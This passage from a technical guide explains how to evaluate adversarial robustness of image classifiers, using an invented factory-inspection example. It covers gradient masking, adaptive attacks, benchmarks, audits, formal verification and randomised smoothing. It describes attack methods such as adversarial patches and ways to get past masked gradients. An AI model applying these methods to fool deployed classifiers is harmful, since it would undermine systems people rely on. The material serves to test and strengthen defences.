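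The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many parameters then beat it by about one point, using the same amount of computation.

In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. The number of years is not very reliable, because the forecast extends the fitted curve to hundreds of millions of times the computation of the largest training run. The 90% ceiling is better supported, because three members of Bartoldson's team and the language model GPT-4 also tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. On 727 of them, the original label no longer matched what people could see, and some clearly showed a different animal. If the people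 had correctly labelled every test image outside those 2,629, they would have scored 90.46% on average.

The panel was small, with three people from the same team, but its finding matters for setting an acceptance criterion. At this bound the attack sometimes changes which answer is right, so requiring 95% robust accuracy would partly reward models for being wrong. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The factory should also have inspectors look at a sample of attacked images, in case the attack has hidden a thin crack.

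On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that robustness kept improving as they scaled up to a billion parameters and five billion training samples. Their best model used about 15 times the computation of the previous record holder, even though they had greatly reduced the computation by doing most of the training with small images and a two-step attack. Larger networks needed more varied data to benefit from their size. In one comparison using only ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, the largest model did slightly worse than the next largest.

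More computation can't make up for training against the wrong attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation text classifiers need to limit a strong attack's success rate to 10%. When training used only a weaker attack based on random tokens (words or pieces of words), no model of any size met that limit.

Developers can also use more computation when the model runs. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that vision-language models, mostly small ones, can become more robust by using more computation for each answer, provided their training has prepared them to use it. For the factory, gaining robustness this way would use up more of the 50 milliseconds and 2 joules allowed per image.

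### Whether small pixel changes represent real attackers

Changing every pixel by a few steps requires altering the digital picture after the camera has taken it. In a factory, an intruder with that access could instead feed the model an old photograph of a sound part. An outsider would more likely put paint or a sticker on the part itself, which changes a few pixels by a large amount and falls far outside any L∞ bound of a few steps. When users upload their own pictures, as on social media, attackers control every pixel but have no reason to stop at 4/255 as long as the picture still serves their purpose.

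Testers can adapt the optimisation to such attackers by changing the set of allowed changes. For a sticker, they let the pixels inside a small patch $p$ take any value and search for the patch that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(A(x, p, t)),\, y)\right]$$

Here $A$ places the patch on the picture, and $t$ stands for a random position, angle and lighting. The averaging matters because the patch has to work wherever the part lies on the belt. The testers then print the patch, stick it on real parts and photograph them.

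Reznik and colleagues dropped the limit on size altogether. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed, each with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with the people about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of 50%, since exactly one of the two networks must match each choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training a model to resist small pixel changes evidently doesn't make it classify pictures as people do.

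Pixel bounds are still used despite this criticism, mainly because they are practical. When the bound is small enough, the original label usually still holds, so a laboratory can test thousands of images automatically and another laboratory can repeat the test. If changes are unrestricted, someone has to judge the correct label for every new image, which is why Reznik and colleagues needed over 10,000 human judgements.

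Some evidence also suggests that robustness to one kind of pixel attack carries over to another. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only against L∞ attacks, but it kept 70.4% accuracy under an L2 attack. The best earlier model with the same kind of training kept 56.2%. But the protection is uneven. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several norms and found that the worst-case score was 23.5 points lower on average.

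The pixel bound therefore works best as a minimum requirement. A model that changes its answer when nobody can see a difference in the image has a fault, whoever the likely attacker is, and testing for that fault takes little computation. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to stickers, so a factory that distrusts its suppliers should keep the 4/255 criterion and add a second one for printed patches, with its own size limit.

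## Why attack tests overstate robustness, and how to check them

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a stronger attack might cause errors that the attacks tested did not. In the invented factory example, adding attack B to attack A lowered the model's score from 66% to 54%. Adding a third attack could lower the score further but could not raise it.

Testing more images does not correct this error, because a confidence bound accounts for an unlucky sample of images but not for a weak attack. The 95% lower confidence bound for attack A was 63.5%, well above the 54% left after attack B. It is safe to reject a model that falls clearly short of its criterion, since a better attack would only lower its score, but it is safe to accept a model only if the attack was strong.

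### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss. If that gradient is useless, they fail even when small changes to the input would cause errors. Researchers call this gradient masking, and developers sometimes cause it on purpose and sometimes by accident.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses rounding to illustrate the problem. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a model takes a single brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 and calls a part sound if $x$ is above 0.5. A cracked part has $x = 0.487$. The factory's bound of 4/255 is about 0.0157, so an attacker can raise $x$ to 0.5027 and make the model call the cracked part sound. A gradient attack finds this change easily, because the model's score for "sound" rises with $x$.

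Now the developer adds a step that rounds $x$ up to the next hundredth:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 100x \rceil}{100}$$

Rounding turns 0.487 and the values just above and below it into 0.49, so the slope there is zero and the attack fails because it has no direction to follow. But 0.5027 becomes 0.51, and the model still calls the cracked part sound, so rounding has stopped the attack without removing the error. A few random guesses would find the error when the input is a single value, but they would rarely find it among the 150,528 values of a real image.

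An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it. Because $h(x)$ is nearly equal to $x$, the attacker can run the model with the rounding step but calculate the gradient as if the step were not there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method, which also works on other steps that have no useful gradient.

Defences can also mask gradients in two other ways. Some add randomness, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable, and the attacker has to average it over many runs. Others process the image in a long loop, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can get around this by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, and skipping the loop when calculating the gradient.

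### Re-evaluations of published defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Their developers had claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the bounds the developers had set. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and one of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of about 8/255, consistent with its developers' claims.

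Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no published defences had undergone such a test in 2017, about a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences, got past every one and found that most added no robustness.

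The developers' adaptive tests had often reused an attack designed against an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own. Most were ordinary gradient searches with a loss that suited the defence. In several cases the developers' loss had measured success so poorly that even a perfect search would not have produced errors.

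These counts don't give a general failure rate, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas. But all had passed peer review at leading conferences, so a buyer can't assume that reviewers have verified a published robustness figure. More recent defences have failed in the same way. *Auto-ART* cites work from 2025 on purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before the model classifies it. Purification's apparent robustness collapsed once the attackers calculated the gradients correctly and took enough samples to account for the generator's randomness.

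### Defences with dummy classes

AutoAttack can also overstate robustness by optimising the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with defences that pair each real label with a "dummy" label. During training, the model learns to assign clean images to the real label and attacked images to its dummy. In use, the system converts any dummy label back to the real one.

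With such a defence, the factory's model would have four labels: "sound", "cracked" and a dummy for each. Suppose an attacked picture of a cracked part scores 2 for "cracked", 5 for its dummy and 1 for "sound". AutoAttack tries to make any other label score higher than the right one, and the dummy already does. But the system converts the dummy back to "cracked", so its answer is still correct.

If $z_y$ is the score of the right label and $z_{y'}$ that of its dummy, an attacker needs

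$$\max(z_y, z_{y'}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y'\}} z_i$$

AutoAttack is designed only to push the true class's score below the highest other score ($z_y < \max_{i \neq y} z_i$), which is easiest to do by raising the dummy class's score. Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both the true class's score and the dummy's, adjusting the weight on each during the attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it cut one leading defence's measured robustness from 58.61% to 29.52%.

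Even the lower figure is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack could reduce it further. Against a version of the defence built on ordinary adversarial training, 100 steps of the new attack left an accuracy of 35.60%, and 1,000 steps that also aimed at particular wrong labels reduced it to 26.42%. AutoAttack is still a sensible first test, but a defence that changes what the model's outputs mean needs an attack written for it.

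### AttackBench: testing the attacks

Even a well-chosen attack can give a misleading result if it is poorly implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. Each was run against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some with defences and some without.

Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which calculate the model's answer, and backward passes, which calculate the gradient. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks restart several times or make extra calculations within each step. The benchmark also saves the best altered image found within this limit, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

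To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy against the size of the perturbation and measure the area under the curve. A strong attack brings accuracy down quickly and leaves a small area. They compare it with an ideal attack, which they construct by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. If $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the bound at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ the areas for the tested and ideal attacks up to that bound, the optimality score is

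$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

For example, if clean accuracy is 0.96 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10 brightness steps, $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9.6. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 4.0 and the tested one 5.4, the score is 4.2/5.6, or 75%. The attack's overall score is the average over models. The ideal attack is only the best combination of existing ones, so an attack that scores 100% may still miss errors.

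None of the attacks reached 100%, which supports combining several. More surprisingly, a single attack's score can depend a lot on the software. The table shows results for Auto-PGD, which is also part of AutoAttack.

| Images and norm | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% (inventors' code) | 26% (ART library) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 97.5% (inventors' code or AdvLib library) | 77.5% (ART library) |
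| ImageNet, L2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (inventors' code) |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (inventors' code) |

The L1 norm in the first row adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop from 90.9% to 26% to the number of starting points. ART, a widely used toolbox, starts the attack from five random points by default, while the attack's original code starts from one. The extra starts used up the budget before the attack could look for smaller changes. ART's version might do much better with more computation, but a tester who kept the default settings and a tight budget would have overestimated the model's robustness.

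On ImageNet, the inventors' code did worse than AdvLib's. The two versions used different losses by default, so using the original code is not a safe rule either. The team also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. The team's later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), warns that a certification based on flawed attacks may be invalid.

### Planting a weakness

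Testers can find out whether an attack is strong enough by giving it a model that they know to be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to build one out of the defended model itself. For each test image:

1. Generate random altered copies of the image, some well inside the perturbation bound and some exactly on it.
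2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups of copies.
3. Check that it separates them perfectly. The copies on the bound now get a different label from the original image, so at least one successful attack must exist.
4. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the new model and record whether it finds an error.

An attack that often fails in this test is too weak to support any claim about the real model. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try random guessing with about the same number of attempts, because a test that guessing can pass is too easy.

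They applied this test to the developers' evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. In one, the attack found the planted error for only 4% of images. The code had left part of the network in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. When they fixed this and raised the attack's steps from 20 to 75, it found every planted error, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but its developers' attack had ignored the detector. An attack that accounted for it cut the robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

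The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack tried to change the model's current answer instead of moving it away from the right answer, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. This flaw has no effect on the planted model, which always starts with the right answer. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder. An evaluation must therefore pass the test to be trusted, but passing does not prove that it is sound. The test still takes little effort and gives a clear result, and a factory could reasonably require it of every supplier.

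A newer method also plants examples, but for a different purpose. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) give a wrong label to a small share of the training images, which they call canaries, and then train the model with its usual defence. They choose images that probably lie close to the boundary between two labels. If the trained model has learned a canary's wrong label, they search for a small change to the image that makes the model predict the right one.

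With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 1% canaries, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries whose wrong label the model had learned. A conventional attack at the same bound of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. Across three defences with robust accuracy between about 50% and 53%, the search's success rate on canaries ranged from 64.29% to 91.10%. For two defences with robustness proofs, no canary changed its label within the proven distance.

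The canaries probe a model's weakest points, but they do not show whether the attack is strong. A canary looks like the thousands of correctly labelled images around it, so pushing the model back towards the right label should be easier than pushing it towards a wrong one. The 91.10% figure is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating how often a real attacker would succeed. The auditor also has to retrain the model, so the audit tests a retrained version rather than the product itself.

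### A checklist for attack tests

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a long list of checks from evaluations that had gone wrong. Six checks, drawn from that list and the later work, cover most of the known problems:

1. Increase the number of steps. The success rate should never fall, because an attack that keeps its best result loses nothing by searching longer. If doubling the steps still raises the success rate, the attack needed more time. If a one-step attack beats a longer one, the longer search has probably got stuck.
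2. Remove the bound. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so the attack should succeed on every image. In AttackBench, one library's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images with no limit on the change.
3. Compare white-box attacks with black-box attacks and random noise. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack that does better points to masked gradients. Testers should compare the results image by image, because averages can hide such cases.
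4. Start from several random points, since a search can get stuck near one of them. Each start needs its own full allowance of steps, or the restarts can weaken the attack, as they did in ART.
5. Repeat the test with a second implementation. A large difference between the two reveals a bug or a bad default setting.
6. Write an adaptive attack. Standard attacks were successful against earlier defences, and a new defence may block them without making the model more robust.

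Suppose the factory's model keeps 71% accuracy under PGD and 64% under Square, a black-box attack. Both figures are above the 60% criterion, but it would be careless to report the lower one and pass the model. Unlike PGD, Square does not use the model's gradients, so it should not have lowered accuracy further. The gradients are probably masked, and the true figure could be far below 64%, so the testers need to find the cause before they report anything.

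Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) provide an example in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Athalye and colleagues had described five warning signs of masked gradients, which overlap with the first three checks above. Developers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that their defences were sound. Popovic and colleagues examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs.

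A ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet categories had 50.94% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 without the noise and 60.60% with it, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 runs to cancel out the randomness, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the defence had made the model less robust. Only this adaptive attack revealed the loss, so it is the one item on the list that testers should never skip.

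### Scores that need no attack

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by measuring robustness without an attack. The best-known score, CLEVER, comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) and estimates how far an image is from the nearest error. Let $g$ be the model's score for the right label minus its score for a wrong one, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $g$ within a distance $R$ of the image $x_0$. The model can't switch to that wrong label within a distance of

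$$\epsilon = \min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\; R\right)$$

For example, if the lead is 3 and can shrink by at most 6 per unit of distance, no error is closer than 0.5, provided $R$ is at least 0.5. This would be a proof if $L$ were known, but $L$ is too hard to calculate for a large network. CLEVER instead measures the slope at many random points and estimates the steepest slope using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima.

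Goodfellow objects that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, and the estimate can be too high. Masked gradients make CLEVER overstate robustness, just as they make attack tests overstate it. If a model rounds its input, the slope is zero at almost every sampled point, and CLEVER gives the model an extremely high robustness score. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can have the same effect, and the user gets no warning.

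Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that the score is meant for people who know how the network processes its input. They can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding step, as Athalye and colleagues do in their attacks. Calculated this way on an ImageNet network, the average score against the second most likely label was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with coarse rounding of the colours, so the rounding no longer inflated the score.

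The reply deals with rounding steps that the user knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that case. His objection still holds for masking that nobody has noticed. Using CLEVER therefore requires the same search for masking as an adaptive attack. If that search misses something, an attack at least produces altered images that anyone can check. The original paper reports that, for two ImageNet networks, CLEVER's estimate was below the smallest change found by two attacks on more than 96% of images. On the few others, an attack had caused an error with a smaller change than CLEVER's estimated minimum, so the estimate was certainly wrong.

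*Auto-ART* describes a newer score, RDI, which measures how clearly a network separates the categories in its internal values. Computing it is about 30 times faster than running an attack, but its developers have validated it only on convolutional networks. Scores like these can help a developer choose which of 50 candidate models to attack first, but they are not good enough for an acceptance test.

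### Who should run the test

A poorly run attack test makes a model look more robust than it is. A developer who spends months on a defence and then sees the first attacks fail has a strong incentive to stop testing. Carlini and colleagues say developers must then try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Developers should do this because they know the model best, but the record of broken defences suggests it is not enough, so an outsider who gains from finding a flaw should repeat the test.

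To test robustness properly, an outside auditor needs the model's parameters, the code for every step between the camera and the answer, and permission to modify that code. Permission to send pictures to the model isn't enough, because a model with no robustness can look robust under black-box attacks alone, as the face-recognition network in the previous section did. An auditor who can't modify the code can't bypass a rounding step when calculating gradients or replace the last layer to plant a weakness. A canary audit also requires the training data and the training procedure.

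The auditor should receive the exact model that the developer tested and a short script that runs it from start to finish. This saves a lot of time, since the team behind the 2018 re-evaluation spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. The developer's own attack code and settings are also useful, because most of the flaws that Zimmermann and colleagues found were in the evaluation rather than the defence.

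A developer may object that handing all this over would help real attackers. Auditing the model on the developer's own computers would reduce the risk of a leak. But if the model's robustness depends on secrecy, the objection is a bad sign, because security engineers generally assume that attackers will learn how a system works. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the owner can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the model, which is true of an encryption key but not of a hidden rounding step.

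The auditor also has to test the claim as the developer stated it. If the claim covers changes of up to 4/255, an error at 8/255 is worth reporting but does not refute it. Because no number of failed attacks can prove that a model is robust, the report should state which attacks the auditor designed for this model, how long the work took and how much computation it used. A score of 62% after an afternoon with a standard tool is much weaker evidence than the same score after three weeks of attempts to break the model.

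## Proving robustness mathematically

A robustness proof shows that no attack within a stated bound can succeed on a particular input, whereas a failed attack shows only that the attack tried did not work. Engineers can now produce such proofs for many small networks, and for very large ones designed for the purpose. But models that can be proven robust are far less accurate than the best models that researchers have tested only by attack. A bug in the proving software or rounding in the computer's arithmetic can also make a proof false for the model in the product.

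### What a proof covers

Each proof covers only one input, so testers attempt a separate proof for every test image. They then calculate the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), calls this share certified robust accuracy, though "proved accuracy" is a clearer name. The share is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, whereas an attack test gives an upper limit.

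In the invented factory example, 540 of 1,000 images survived both attacks. Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, proves the model robust on 310 of them. The true share of the 1,000 images on which the model is robust then lies between 31% and 54%. For the remaining 230 of the 540, nobody has found either a successful attack or a proof.

### Bounding a small network by hand

The simplest proofs use interval arithmetic, which works out the range of every number inside the network. Take a tiny network with two inputs:

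$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A positive value of $f$ means class A. At the input (1, 0.5), $f$ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the answer is A. To find out whether the answer stays the same when each input can vary by up to 0.2, a tester calculates:

1. $x_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7.
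2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.9.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.
4. $f$ is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and at most 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.

The value is always positive, which proves class A for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

If the inputs can vary by 0.3, the sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and the difference between −0.1 and 1.1. The lower bound on $f$ is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, which is too low to prove that the answer stays A. It does stay A, because the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest sum, which requires $x_1$ = 0.7, with the largest difference, which requires $x_1$ = 1.3, and no single input has both values. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

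Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping track of how each number depends on the inputs. The sum is always positive, so its ReLU is simply $x_1 + x_2$. The difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ can have either sign, so its ReLU has a bend. The tester replaces it with the straight line between its end points, which never runs below it:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{1.1}{1.2}\,(z + 0.1)$$

Substituting this into $f$ gives

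$$f \ge \frac{x_1 + 23x_2 - 1.1}{12}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1$ = 0.7 and $x_2$ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. Because this minimum is positive, the relaxation proves class A, which the intervals could not. The table shows both calculations for other ranges.

| Each input varies by | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
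| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

### Complete and incomplete methods

At 0.45 the relaxation fails too, although the class is still A throughout the range. The tester can prove this by treating the two sides of the bend separately. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $f = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the second ReLU is zero and $f = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.6. Since $f$ is positive in both cases, class A holds. At 0.55 the same split leads to a counterexample, the input (1, −0.05), where $f$ is −0.1.

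In branch and bound, a verifier first tries a quickly computed bound on the whole problem, splits it into cases if the bound is inconclusive, and splits again only the cases that remain undecided. The method is complete, meaning that with enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation on their own are incomplete. They sometimes return "unknown" for an input on which the model is robust, so an "unknown" is not evidence of weakness.

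Complete verification takes a lot of computation because each ReLU whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a description of the winning verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, by its developers. The verifier runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on graphics processors. For each undecided ReLU, it uses one straight line above the bend and one below. The slope of the lower line can be chosen within limits, and the "alpha" part of the method adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The "beta" part includes the condition for each case, such as $x_1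 \ge x_2$, when computing the bound.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP runs all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each task. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before.

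Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The tasks were hand-picked, so readers can infer little from these results about how often a verifier would succeed on a buyer's model. The table shows the winner's results by type of network.

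| Task | Parameters | Input values | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

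The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tasks allow a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller and the bound is only 1/255, yet the winner left more than a third of their tasks unsolved. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own relaxation. The developers had also removed every image for which a simple method could prove robustness.

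Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, checking one property took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN took about two seconds for many of these checks.

Networks with few inputs also allow stronger claims. A proof about a photograph covers only small changes to that photograph, but a verifier can cover every possible state of a controller with two to six inputs. The competition had 12 such tasks, and three tools settled them all, with six proofs and six counterexamples. An aviation authority could use such a proof directly because it does not depend on the choice of test inputs.

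A success rate can be high even when the proofs cover only tiny changes to the input. In one set of 100 tasks, an indoor robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of them and found counterexamples for six. These six may not be real failures, because the tasks let each pixel vary independently over the range it covers during the movement, which allows images no camera could take.

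### Networks built to be provable

Developers of large networks can avoid the search for a proof by limiting how fast the network's outputs can change. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. The CLEVER score estimates a local version of this from random samples, but a proof needs a guaranteed upper limit. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest label scores, no change with an L2 length of up to

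$$R = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer. Suppose a network with $L = 1$ gives a picture 3.1 for "cracked" and 1.7 for "sound". The radius $R$ is 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99. The calculation needs only the scores from one ordinary run of the model.

The guaranteed limit is useless for an ordinary network, because it is the product of all the layers' constants. Twenty layers that each magnify changes by at most 1.5 give a limit of about 3,300, which shrinks the radius by the same factor. Developers therefore build every layer so that it doesn't magnify changes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that until recently most such networks had no more than 32 million parameters. Its own design has one to two billion on ImageNet. The design uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and mixes neighbouring parts of the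 image by shifting them sideways. At an L2 bound of 1, it improved proved accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. A buyer can't add this guarantee to an existing model, because the developer has to design and train the network for it.

The radius also has to match the claim. The factory's criterion of 4 steps per pixel value allows changes with an L2 length of up to 6.1. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.99 evenly over all the pixel values, each moves by only about 0.65 of a step. A proof with a radius of 0.99 is therefore valid but falls far short of the criterion.

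### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works with any classifier, whatever its internal structure. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the original model on each and returns the most common label. To prove robustness for one picture, a tester proceeds as follows:

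1. Run the model on a few noisy copies, for example 100, and note the most common label.
2. Run it on a large fresh set of noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound $p$ on the label's probability.
4. If $p$ is above one half, the proved L2 radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

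This is the same distance that Ford and colleagues' formula gives for a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so moving the picture by less than $R$ leaves the label with more than half the votes, whatever shape the real boundary has. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and an attacker may still fool the original model within the same distance.

The number of samples limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the zero-failure arithmetic gives $p = 0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993, at 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $R$ can't exceed about 0.95, however robust the model is. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 1.09. More noise would raise it faster, but the model still has to recognise the picture. A $\sigma$ of 0.25 is already about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, more than three times the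 noise in the factory's criterion, and a thin crack could easily disappear in it.

Proving even a modest radius takes a lot of computation. If the factory's computer could process 1,000 noisy copies a second (an invented figure), a proof for one picture would take 100 seconds, and proofs for 1,000 pictures about 28 hours. The product also has to classify each part by a majority vote over noisy copies, and even 100 copies would take 100 milliseconds, twice the factory's limit. The proofs are also probabilistic, so at 99.9% confidence each, up to one in 1,000 can be expected to be false.

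### A statistical bound on one attack

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, offer a guarantee that is easier to obtain but much weaker. To guard against badly chosen attack settings, PROSAC limits the harm that one named attack can do under the worst of a fixed list of settings. For a setting $\lambda$, the risk is

$$\mathcal{R}(\lambda) = P(\text{the model is right on } x \text{ and wrong on the attacked } x)$$

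The testers choose a maximum risk $\alpha$ and an error probability $\zeta$. For each setting, they calculate a p-value, an upper bound on the chance of seeing so few successful attacks if the true risk were above $\alpha$. They pass the model only if the largest p-value is at most $\zeta$. Each setting requires a full attack on the test set, so a search procedure picks the settings that look most dangerous.

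Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures with $\alpha$ = 10% and $\zeta$ = 5%. A model can then pass only if the worst setting turns at most about 80 right answers into wrong ones. The method works on large standard models.

But the result holds only for the named attack. In the factory example, attack B succeeded on 120 images that had survived attack A, and a PROSAC result for attack A would not have covered them. The bound is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular image will withstand the attack. Since the risk counts only correct answers that the attack makes wrong, a model that labels every part as sound has a risk of zero.

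Feng and colleagues suggest that the method can help providers comply with the AI Act. It fits the Act's requirement that providers set probabilistic thresholds in advance. Despite the words "provably safe" in the paper's full title, a buyer should read the result as an attack test with a confidence bound.

### Proved and attack-measured accuracy

Ladner and colleagues list results for six networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images. The table shows the better of two networks for each combination of image type and bound.

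| Images and L∞ bound | Clean accuracy | Proved accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Among models tested with attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, the best has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, more than twice the proved figure. Its accuracy under attack is also higher than the provable network's accuracy on clean images.

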